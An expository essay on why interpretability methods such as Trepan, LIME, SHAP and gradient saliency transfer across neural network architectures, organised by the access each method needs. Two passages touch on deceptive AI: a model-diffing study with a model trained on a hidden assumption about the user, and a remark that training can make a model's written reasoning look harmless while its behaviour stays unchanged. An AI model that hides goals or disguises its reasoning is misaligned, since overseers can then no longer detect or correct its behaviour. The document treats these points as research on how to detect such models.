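# Why some neural network analysis methods carry over to new architectures: the explanation from access requirements

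## What access and portability mean, and what the claim says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training, not from instructions written by a person. Nobody chose those numbers one by one, so reading them gives little idea of why a network classes a picture as a dog or finishes a sentence in a certain way. Since the late 1980s researchers have developed methods for explaining such behaviour, first called rule extraction and later explainable AI and interpretability. Network designs have changed several times since then, and researchers applied some of the methods to new designs but used others only on the networks they were made for. One explanation is that the methods that lasted needed access only to things that almost every network has. Testing that explanation requires specifying what a network has and what each method needs from it.

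### Networks and their designs

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. In the simplest kind, the feedforward network that El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe, every unit of a layer forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For a whole layer,

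$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $W_l$ and $b_l$ hold the layer's weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The vector $h_l$, the layer's activation, is different for every input. The last layer's vector is the output, for instance one score for each class of image.

A gradient is a rate of change. If raising the brightness of one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that pixel is about 2. Training also uses gradients. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing them, works backward through the layers from the error at the output to find how the error would change with each weight. An analyst can therefore compute gradients for any network trained this way.

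A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, so each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. Each filter produces a map of where it responded, and pooling layers condense these maps. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carries a memory vector from step to step. Its gates, small learned functions with values between 0 and 1, control how much of the memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes to the output.

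A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the positions of a text in parallel and moves information between them through attention heads, which compute how much weight each position gives to the others. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, a running vector at every position. A state-space model carries a fixed-size state along the sequence, as an LSTM does, but updates it by a linear rule, which makes fast parallel training possible. A pure state-space model has no attention heads, so a method that uses them cannot run on it.

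### Five levels of access

An access requirement is what a method must be able to read from a network, or change in it, to run. The lowest requirement is to query outputs, which means the analyst chooses inputs and records what comes out. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs only this. As Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) describe it in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, LIME makes copies of one input with randomly chosen pieces removed (words deleted from a sentence, or patches of a picture painted over in a neutral colour), collects the network's outputs for these copies and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients are attributions, or scores for how much each piece contributed to the output. Query access varies in how much detail the outputs give. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that methods for classifiers often require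 the continuous score for a class, whereas an interface might give only the winning label.

The next kind of access is the ability to compute gradients. Sensitivity Analysis (Baehrens et al., 2010) takes the gradient of one output score with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise that score fastest. The analyst does not need to know which layers are between the input and the score, only that the network is differentiable from one to the other.

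Reading activations requires access to the values computed at some layer inside the network. TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues (2018), takes pictures that contain a concept such as stripes and pictures that do not, records one layer's activation for each, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. A small classifier trained on activations to predict some property is called a probe. The direction that separates the two sets represents the concept. TCAV then measures how the network's output changes along that direction, which also requires gradients, so a single method can need more than one level of access.

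An analyst may also change activations while the network runs. Causal tracing, a technique in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), works on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a language model completes with "Seattle". The experimenters first run the model normally. In a second run, they corrupt the words that name the subject, which makes the answer wrong, and then restore selected activations to their values from the normal run. If restoring the activations at one place brings "Seattle" back, something there mattered for the answer.

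At the fifth level, a method refers to named parts of the network, which makes it structure-tied. For each filter in a convolutional network, Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) enlarges the filter's map to the size of the picture and picks the labelled concept (a colour, texture or object) whose outline in the picture overlaps most with the map. The method can't be applied unchanged to a network without filters, because such a network has no filter maps.

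The access explanation separates the first four levels from the fifth, though the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Every network has layers to read, but a convolutional layer's activation is a stack of maps, while a transformer layer's activation has one vector per word or word-piece. Someone who takes a probe from one to the other still has to decide where to read.

Access here means what a method needs, not what an analyst is allowed to use. If a company offers a model only through a web interface that withholds gradients, an analyst cannot run Sensitivity Analysis on it, even though the network has gradients like any other. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives two advantages of black-box methods, which only choose inputs and read outputs. They work without access to the network's internal structure, and nobody has to adapt them to a particular architecture or a new type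 of layer. Only the second advantage is relevant to why methods carry over to new architectures. The first would make black-box methods popular even if architectures never changed, so their popularity on closed models is weak evidence about why methods carry over.

### From translucency to portability

The idea that access and range of use are linked comes from rule extraction, which tries to restate a trained network as a set of if-then rules. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified existing techniques along several dimensions, one of which they named translucency. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarizes translucency as the distinction between analyzing individual nodes and analyzing the network's total function.

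SUBSET and RULENEG, two techniques in Duch's overview, lie at opposite ends of that dimension. For each hidden and output unit, SUBSET searches for combinations of incoming weights that are enough to push the unit over its threshold. With N incoming weights there are 2<sup>N</sup> combinations, more than a million for N = 20, so users had to limit the search with heuristics. RULENEG queries the network without examining its weights. It takes an input that the existing rules misclassify, negates the input's features one by one, and adds a feature to a new rule whenever negating it changes the network's answer. Trepan also queries the network, and grows a decision tree from the answers. In this taxonomy, techniques like SUBSET are "decompositional", techniques like RULENEG are "pedagogical", and mixtures are "eclectic".

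In 1995, portability was a separate dimension from access and had a different meaning from today's. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it concerned the demands a technique makes on the network's architecture and training. RULEX, for example, works only on a special network of local response units, trained with some of its weights held fixed. Under that definition, a technique could inspect every unit and still be portable, as long as it accepted networks trained in the ordinary way. But the same review later merges the two dimensions by describing portable methods as those that use no internal information and can run on any network.

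Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning treats access and portability as separate but related properties. Its chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, which follows Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), defines translucency as how much a method relies on looking into the model, and portability as the range of models on which the method works. A method that only manipulates inputs and observes predictions has zero translucency. According to Molnar, low translucency makes a method more portable because the method treats the model as a black box, while high translucency gives the method more information to build an explanation from. Molnar is describing a design trade-off and does not claim to have found which methods lasted.

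AI safety researchers applied this point to future architectures in a forum discussion of Stephen Casper's post "EIS VI", which criticised mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks part by part. One participant wondered whether existing interpretability research would become obsolete if transformers turned out not to be the final design. A commenter was not very worried, because some methods are model-agnostic and would transfer fine, and some others have close analogues for other architectures. The commenter's example was ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model. ROME is specific to transformers, but it draws on causal tracing and rank-one editing (a minimal kind of change to a weight matrix), which are more general principles.

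### Where the line falls

"Model-agnostic" is too narrow a term for the access explanation because, in the usual taxonomies, it covers only methods that query the model. Schwalbe and Finzel, whose taxonomy merges the terms of more than 50 surveys, class the gradient methods behind visual heatmaps as "strictly model-specific". Camburu puts saliency maps and integrated gradients, two gradient-based attribution methods, among the white-box methods, which assume access to the architecture. Robnik-Šikonja, in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (2018), contrasts gradient approaches, "limited to neural networks", with perturbation approaches that suit any prediction model.

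As Robnik-Šikonja's wording shows, these taxonomies compare neural networks with all other machine learning models, including decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another and so has no useful gradient. Gradient methods are therefore restricted for someone who needs one tool to work on both trees and networks. But the access explanation is about moving from one neural network to another, where the restriction mostly disappears because backpropagation requires gradients in all of them. So its dividing line is at a higher level of access, between methods that change activations and methods that name parts of the network.

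The standard classes also group methods that the access explanation has to separate. Schwalbe and Finzel's model-specific class contains both Sensitivity Analysis, which needs a gradient but no particular kind of layer, and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method, which they describe as depending on a convolutional architecture. A label can also understate the access a method needs. The same survey lists Validity Interval Analysis, a rule extractor that Thrun published in 1995, as model-agnostic. In Duch's summary, the technique assigns an interval of allowed values to every unit of the network and then refines the intervals, which is hard to reconcile with access to inputs and outputs alone. One has to look at what a method's definition refers to in order to place it at a level.

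### Transfer, rebuilding and being right

For testing the explanation, portability means the range of architectures on which a method can run. This definition leaves out how much access the method needs. A definition that included access, like the second one in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, would make the explanation true by definition.

Researchers can apply a method to a new architecture by direct transfer or by rebuilding. In direct transfer, they use the method with its definition unchanged. In rebuilding, they derive new rules so that a method tied to a network's structure can run where it previously could not. For instance, layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backward through a network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer, and a new kind of layer may need a new rule for distributing the score. The "close analogues" in the forum comment are rebuilt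 methods, and they count differently from methods that transferred directly.

The comment's "more general principles" are harder to interpret. Any method will transfer to every network if it is described as loosely as "find the parts that matter." The opposite mistake is to count every code adjustment as a rebuilding of the method. A fair test is to take each method as its inventors defined it and check whether that definition still refers to something in the new network.

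A method can transfer directly to a new architecture, or be rebuilt for it, and still give incorrect results. LIME will produce coefficients for any network that returns scores, including one whose behaviour around the input no linear model can match. Molnar's chapter treats fidelity, meaning how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions, as a property separate from portability. Camburu warns that black-box methods, though widely used, may give less accurate explanations because they can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the network's inner workings. The access explanation concerns only which methods researchers kept using, so it is consistent with a method spreading to every architecture and being misleading on all of them.

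### The claim, its rivals and a fair test

According to the access explanation, some methods carried over because they required little access, and others did not because they required more. Part of this is nearly a truism, since a method defined on filters cannot run unchanged on a network without filters. The rest could be false. Methods with low requirements might drop out of use even though they could still run. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that work on rule extraction began in 1988, flourished in the 1990s and then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen. That field included RULENEG and Trepan, which needed only a network's outputs. Many methods tied to a particular structure might also survive, if enough people thought them worth rebuilding. Even if low access requirements and survival always went together, something else might cause both.

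Another possible explanation is statistical: methods carried over because they rest on general statistics. Fitting a classifier to vectors is a sound procedure wherever the vectors come from, including the activations of an LSTM or a transformer. If this is right, then of two methods with the same access requirement, the one with the firmer statistical basis should last longer. Improvised methods that last just as long would be evidence against this explanation.

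The causal explanation is that some analysis methods carry over to new architectures because they rest on a general theory of cause and intervention, in which an experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and observes the effect. The theory applies to any system with parts that an experimenter can set. This explanation predicts that methods that change activations will carry over better than methods that only read them. The access explanation predicts no such advantage and, if anything, a slight disadvantage, because changing an activation takes more access than reading it.

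Most successful methods cannot decide between these views. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), is an example. It computes attributions from queries alone, and it also has a theoretical basis in a short list of axioms (one of them is that a feature absent from the input gets no credit) that fix the scores uniquely. If SHAP runs on every new architecture, a believer in access and a believer in good theory will both have expected it. In the language of probability, the ratio

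$$\frac{P(\text{carried over} \mid \text{access explanation})}{P(\text{carried over} \mid \text{theory explanation})}$$

is close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should move nobody. Ten more cases like it would add nothing. What each view leads one to expect depends on how access and theory combine in a method:

| Method's access requirement | General theory behind it | If access is the reason | If theory is the reason |
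|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | Carries over | Carries over |
| Low | Weak | Carries over | Falls out of use |
| Structure-tied | Strong | Falls out of use, or needs rebuilding | Researchers keep it alive, by rebuilding if they must |
| Structure-tied | Weak | Falls out of use | Falls out of use |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations, and the third row does so weakly, because both explanations allow for some rebuilding there. Such cases are also scarce, because low access requirements and good theory tend to occur together. A theory that treats a network purely as a function cannot refer to the network's parts. One example is the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions.

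Comparing closely related methods can help where single cases do not. Camburu lists KernelSHAP as a black-box method and DeepSHAP as a white-box one, though both belong to the SHAP family and come from Lundberg and Lee. Suppose KernelSHAP runs on a new architecture the day it arrives, but DeepSHAP has to wait until someone works out how to handle the new layers. The difference in access could explain the delay, whereas their shared theory could not.

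## Querying a network as a black box, from Trepan to closed language models

Like KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, M-of-N and Trepan are related methods that differ in the access they need. Jude Shavlik's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed both in the 1990s to turn a trained network into rules that a person can read. M-of-N uses the weights entering each unit, while Trepan only queries the network. Because both methods came from the same group, had the same aim and were tested on some of the same data, there are fewer explanations other than access for any difference in the range of networks they could handle.

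### M-of-N: rules from weights

An m-of-n rule lists n conditions and holds when at least m of them are true. For instance, 2-of-{A, C, F} holds if A and C are true, or A and F, or C and F. This form is shorter than writing the rule out with "and" and "or", which takes three clauses for this rule and would take 252 for a 5-of-10 rule.

Towell and Shavlik designed the M-of-N method, described in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, for networks built from prior rules. Their KBANN algorithm translates experts' existing rules about a problem into a network, even if some rules are missing or wrong. Most units correspond to a term in the rules. Heavy weights connect a unit to the terms it depends on, and light weights connect it to other terms so that training can correct the rules. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Training on examples then changes the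 weights, and the M-of-N method turns the trained network back into rules.

This assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, so that the experts' labels still fit. It also assumes that every unit is close to either 0 or 1 on any input, so that the analyst can treat it as a statement that is true or false.

The paper's example is a unit Z with seven incoming links, from A to G. The weights from A, C and F are near 6 and the other four are near 1. The unit switches on if its total input exceeds 10.9. The method has six steps:

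1. Group links with similar weights. Here the groups are {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which is 6.1 for the strong links and 1.1 for the weak ones.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. The four weak links add at most 4.4, and one strong link brings the total only to 10.5. Two strong links give 12.2 without help, so the weak group makes no difference.
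4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since treating units as strictly on or off has changed the network a little.
5. Write each unit as a rule. If 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9, then Z.
6. Simplify where the arithmetic allows it. If 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z.

Grouping also makes the search manageable. SUBSET, the older technique that looks for sufficient combinations of weights, might have to check 128 combinations for seven links. If the links are in groups of three and four, only the number of active links in each group matters, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 cases.

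Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA-sequence problems, where the experts' original rules classified 50% and 61% of the examples correctly. On examples the networks had not seen, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks themselves and more accurate than SUBSET's rules. But they limited the method to networks built from rules. Networks with random starting weights violated its assumptions, because ordinary training does not specifically push weights into groups.

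### Trepan: rules from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) treats rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network's behaviour is what must be learned. Its algorithm, Trepan, produces a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying one test after another until it reaches a leaf with a class label. Standard tree-learning programs such as C4.5 split the available training examples at every test, so they have few left for choosing the later tests. Trepan can generate new examples whenever it needs them and have the network label them.

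It begins by replacing the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then repeatedly expands the leaf that offers the most room for improvement, as measured by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% agreement, has a score of 0.06. A leaf that 5% reach, with 50% agreement, has a score of only 0.025 and must wait.

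In the published runs, Trepan uses at least 1,000 examples to choose a test for the leaf. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it generates more that satisfy the tests higher up in the tree. It draws each feature's value at random from a distribution estimated on the training data. Trepan picks the single yes-or-no test that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to enlarge it into an m-of-n test by adding conditions one at a time, with or without raising m. It stops growing a branch when the examples indicate with enough confidence that nearly all inputs there get the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

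Suppose a network has the seven inputs of unit Z and answers "yes" exactly when 2-of-{A, C, F} holds, and each input is true half the time, independently of the others. Trepan rates a test by its gain ratio, which is the information the test gives about the answer divided by the information in the test's own result. With enough queries, A, C and F each have a gain ratio of about 0.19, and the other inputs have a gain ratio of zero. If Trepan starts from A and adds C, both 1-of-{A, C} and 2-of-{A, C} have a gain ratio of about 0.38. Adding F to either can produce 2-of-{A, C, F}, which separates the answers perfectly and so has a gain ratio of 1. The finished tree contains only this test, which is the same rule that M-of-N derives from the weights.

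Craven and Shavlik ran Trepan on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer and 40 hidden units. Fidelity in the table is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree.

| Data set | Features | Examples | Fidelity of Trepan's tree | Accuracy: network / Trepan / C4.5 | Internal nodes: Trepan / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 94.1% | 84.5% / 81.8% / 71.0% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
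| Promoters (DNA) | 57 | 468 | 85.7% | 90.6% / 87.6% / 84.4% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 64 | 20,000 | 92.4% | 94.1% / 91.4% / 90.3% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 435 | 95.9% | 92.2% / 90.8% / 89.2% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The promoter tree also disagreed with its network on about one in seven examples, which is a high rate for a tree meant to describe the network. Comparing node counts favours Trepan, because one m-of-n node can contain several conditions and its trees were capped at 15 internal nodes. Measured by conditions, Trepan's promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), the voting trees were about equal, and only the protein-coding trees were much smaller (36 against 155).

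The Trepan paper claimed that the method applied more broadly than its tests showed. It contrasted Trepan with eight earlier extraction methods, one of them by the same authors, and said that Trepan did without "any requirements on either the architecture of the network or its training method". Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gave the argument in more detail. Trepan interacts with a model only by submitting inputs and collecting answers, so the model need not even be a neural network. The method still assumes that the input is a list of feature values and that the output is a category or something that an analyst can sort into categories. Craven added that Trepan could describe a single hidden unit instead of the whole network. That would require reading activations, so the access requirement depends partly on what the analyst wants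 explained.

### The two methods on the same networks

The thesis also compares Trepan directly with an extended version of M-of-N. To make M-of-N usable on ordinary networks, Craven added a training penalty that pulls the weights entering each unit towards a few shared values. He then applied both methods to the same networks, on the promoter data and on NETtalk, a data set about pronouncing English words.

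Trepan's fidelity was 92.1% on NETtalk and 91.7% on promoters, against 91.5% and 89.3% for the extended M-of-N method. Only the promoter difference was statistically significant. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points in both cases. The extracted trees and rule sets differed more in size on NETtalk, where a Trepan tree referred to features about 72 times and an M-of-N rule set about 662 times, but on promoters both needed about 120 references. These results show no advantage for M-of-N, although Molnar's trade-off, in which looking into a model provides more information for the explanation, would suggest one. They are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, because they come from two data sets and an experimenter who had developed both programs.

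One of Craven's results complicates the explanation from access requirements. When he applied the extended M-of-N method to networks trained without the special procedure, the rules were about as accurate as before (on NETtalk, 83.1% against 83.0% with special training). They had roughly 108 more conditions per rule set, but on promoters their length was essentially unchanged. M-of-N could therefore handle more networks than Towell and Shavlik had thought, and part of its apparent dependence on prior rules came from a preference for concise output.

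The remaining requirements concerned the units. Craven noted that M-of-N assumes logistic units (whose output rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) that behave almost like on-off switches. It also assumes that single units stand for meaningful concepts, and its rule sets may grow with the size of the network even if the learned concept is simple. A later network whose units can take any positive value breaks the on-off assumption, but Trepan would need only the network's outputs. This fits the access explanation, although how widely M-of-N applied was a matter of degree even in the 1990s.

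Trepan could run on any classifier, but it did not become a standard tool. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that after almost a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have. Access requirements can't explain this lack of impact, since they were as low in 1999 as they would be later.

### LIME and models not yet invented

The approach became prominent again with a different algorithm, LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they cited Craven and Shavlik's tree paper among earlier work that fits a readable model to another model's predictions. They objected that such work tries to approximate the whole model at once, which makes it hard to be accurate near any particular input. LIME's readable model needs to be accurate only near the input whose prediction a user wants explained.

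LIME chooses the explanation of an input x by solving

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here f is the model under study and G is a class of readable models g, in practice linear ones. The term $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g on altered copies of x, with $\pi_x$ giving more weight to copies that resemble x. $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations, and for text it rules out any that use more than K words. The formula uses only the outputs of f, not its layers, weights or gradients.

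One test of LIME used classifiers of product reviews that people could interpret directly and that used no more than ten features for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that the procedure works where the answer is known, but weaker evidence that it works on networks too complicated for anyone to check.

In another test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test had no comparison group, so being asked twice may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

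Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to apply to any suitable classifier, "even ones that are yet to be proposed". They wrote this in 2016, the year before the transformer appeared, and a transformer that returns class probabilities is as suitable as the convolutional networks of the time were. Under the access explanation, LIME transfers directly. Trepan and LIME require the same level of access and both learn from a model's answers, but they use different algorithms. If one takes each method as its inventors defined it, LIME's success counts as survival for LIME and for query methods as a class, but not for Trepan.

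*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, also from 2016, added a practical argument for such methods: separating the explanation from the model leaves engineers free to use whatever model suits the task. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists sampling variability as a drawback. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different coefficients.

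### Comparing language models through an interface

A language model returns text, and there is often no fixed list of classes whose scores an analyst could explain. Many of the most capable models are also closed, meaning outsiders can submit prompts and collect responses but cannot download the weights. Outsiders can still compare two models for systematic differences in behaviour, which researchers call model diffing.

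Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods for finding differences between two models from their responses alone. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, another language model reads each pair of responses and lists the differences. A clustering program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model gives shorter answers. The method discards a group unless the same model shows the trait in at least 65% of the group's differences.

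The rival method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. The activations come from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The method runs the responses of both models under study through Llama and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's. It needs access to Llama's activations but only query access to the models it compares, so those models can be closed.

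Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A language model judged which response showed the behaviour more strongly, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. They reported the frequency f with which the behaviour appeared and the accuracy a with which the hypothesis named the right model when it did. Earlier work had used a single score equivalent to f(2a − 1). Under that score, a hypothesis gets 0.1 if the behaviour appears in 10% of cases and the hypothesis is right in all of them. It also gets 0.1 if the behaviour appears in every case and the hypothesis is right in only 55% of them.

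The simple method did about as well as the sparse autoencoder on both measures and described behaviour at a higher level. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method reported that the newer one used more tables, while the sparse-autoencoder method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of responses in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. With a version of the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that responses had shrunk from about 496 tokens (words or word-pieces) to 68.

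Both methods missed the trait in a third experiment. The researchers used a version of Google's Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, the judges found it in fewer than 7% of responses, which did not differ significantly from the original model. Kempf and colleagues concluded that methods of this kind cannot find a difference that the responses do not show, and thought that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the trait. This is a serious gap for safety work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise consider safety measures based on behaviour unreliable against a model that has learned to appear aligned.

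Methods that compare two models' internals need access to both. A crosscoder, for example, learns one set of features from both models' activations. In principle the models can have different architectures, but according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), published uses had concentrated on a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Comparing responses works the same way whether or not the architectures match, and the analyst doesn't need to know what they are. Still, the Gemini result only weakly supports the access explanation, because outsiders could only use responses. Qwen and Gemma are more informative because their weights are public, and the low-access methods succeeded once and failed once there.

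### What a black-box method still needs

A black-box method can be used on any architecture, but it requires suitable inputs and outputs. The input must consist of pieces that mean something to a person. Trepan's rules about heart disease are readable because someone had already described each patient with 13 named features. For images, LIME uses patches instead of individual pixels, but Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example where this fails. If a model classifies a picture as "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of patches can express the reason, because the tone covers the whole picture.

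The altered inputs also have to be reasonable. Because Trepan draws each feature separately, it can generate a patient whose age and blood pressure would rarely occur together. The network still produces an output, and the tree may then include tests that describe behaviour real patients would rarely trigger. LIME's deletions can also mislead. Deleting "not" from an instruction to a language model leaves a readable prompt with the opposite meaning, so the change in the response shouldn't be attributed to the importance of one word.

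Finally, many methods need more detailed output than a provider may allow. Kempf and colleagues tried a variant that finds where in a text two models disagree most about the next token, though most of what it found was formatting. The variant feeds the same text to both models and needs at least the probabilities of each model's most likely next tokens. If a provider withholds those probabilities, the variant can't run, even though both models compute them for every token. As with withheld gradients, this limit comes from the provider, not the architecture.

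An analyst can partly work around the limit by repeating queries. Suppose the analyst is using LIME and needs the probability that a model answers "yes". Asking the same question 100 times and counting the answers gives an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.05, if the model samples its answers at random. Using 5,000 altered prompts would then require 500,000 queries. The analyst can also fit LIME to a single yes or no for each prompt, which takes one query instead of 100 but makes the coefficients noisier. If the provider replaces the model during the experiment, the counts will mix answers from two models.

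Written reasoning is also available from outputs alone. Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and where the provider shows these steps, anyone can read them for signs of how the model reached its conclusion. Any architecture that generates text can produce them. Kempf and colleagues suggest extending their comparison to such reasoning, including whether the steps are faithful to what the model does. Their faithfulness depends heavily on training. A developer who rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless may get harmless-looking text with the behaviour unchanged, and a reader with access only to outputs would have trouble detecting this. Trepan was independent of both the architecture and the training method, whereas a change in training may make written reasoning uninformative even if the architecture stays the same.

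## Explaining image classifiers: deconvolution, class activation maps and gradients

Image classifiers allow a closer test of access requirements, because researchers have used several levels of access for the same task, finding which pixels led a network to its answer. Some covered parts of the picture and recorded the output. Others ran the layers in reverse, read the last layer's feature maps or computed gradients. Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks between 2013 and 2017, before transformers became common for images, so one can check which methods' definitions still applied to transformers.

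*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses two methods with different access requirements. The simpler one slides a grey square across the picture and records the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. This occlusion test needs only queries, so it can run on any image classifier that returns a probability.

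Their other method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, traces a single activation back to the picture. The analyst runs the picture through the network, chooses one activation in a layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero and passes the result down through reversed versions of the layers below. Each reversed layer undoes the pooling, removes negative values and applies the original filters flipped vertically and horizontally. The output is an image of the pattern that excited the activation. Zeiler and Fergus used such images to find flaws in the first two layers of a leading network. They then shrank its first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and made them move in smaller steps, which improved its accuracy.

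The two methods can point to different parts of a picture. In one picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A deconvnet explains only the activation the analyst picked, but the classifier combines many.

### Three backward rules for a ReLU unit

A month later, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency, which applies the idea of Sensitivity Analysis to pictures. It displays the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, using the largest of the three channel values if the picture is in colour. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass.

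Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet performs almost the same calculation. At a convolutional layer, backpropagation applies the flipped filters too. The two methods differ only at the ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed a year later, combines both rules. If x is the unit's input on the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches the unit from above on the backward pass, the unit passes down

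$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x>0] \\
\text{deconvnet:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Two units are enough to show the difference:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward value x | 2 | −1 |
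| Backward signal R | −3 | 4 |
| Gradient passes down | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and raising its activation would lower the score. The gradient keeps this negative evidence, and the other two rules discard it. Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change to its input would not affect the score, but the deconvnet still passes its signal down. Only the gradient rule gives a true derivative of the network's output.

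The rules also differ in the access they require. Gradient saliency can use whatever derivative each layer has. For guided backpropagation, the analyst has to find every ReLU and replace its backward rule, so the method is structure-tied, though to a very common component. Many transformers instead use GELU units, which are smooth and let small negative values through, so the condition x > 0 no longer separates "on" from "off". One could remove the negative part of R and multiply the rest by the GELU's derivative, but that would be a new rule, which Springenberg and colleagues did not define.

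### Pooling switches and a network without pooling

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map and discards its position. The deconvnet needs a record of these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus called switches, to undo this step. Backpropagation uses the same positions automatically, because only the largest value in each region affected the output, so only that value receives a gradient.

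Springenberg and colleagues built a network that had no switches to record. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time, which shrinks the feature maps just as pooling does. Removing pooling did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network had an error rate of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the version with pooling.

The deconvnet produced recognizable patterns for the first three layers of a larger network without max-pooling, but gave no sharp structure for higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked for those layers too. To compare the methods directly, Springenberg and colleagues inserted max-pooling into the trained network to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, whereas the deconvnet failed completely without them. They cautioned that inserting pooling after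 training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner images on another network that had max-pooling from the start.

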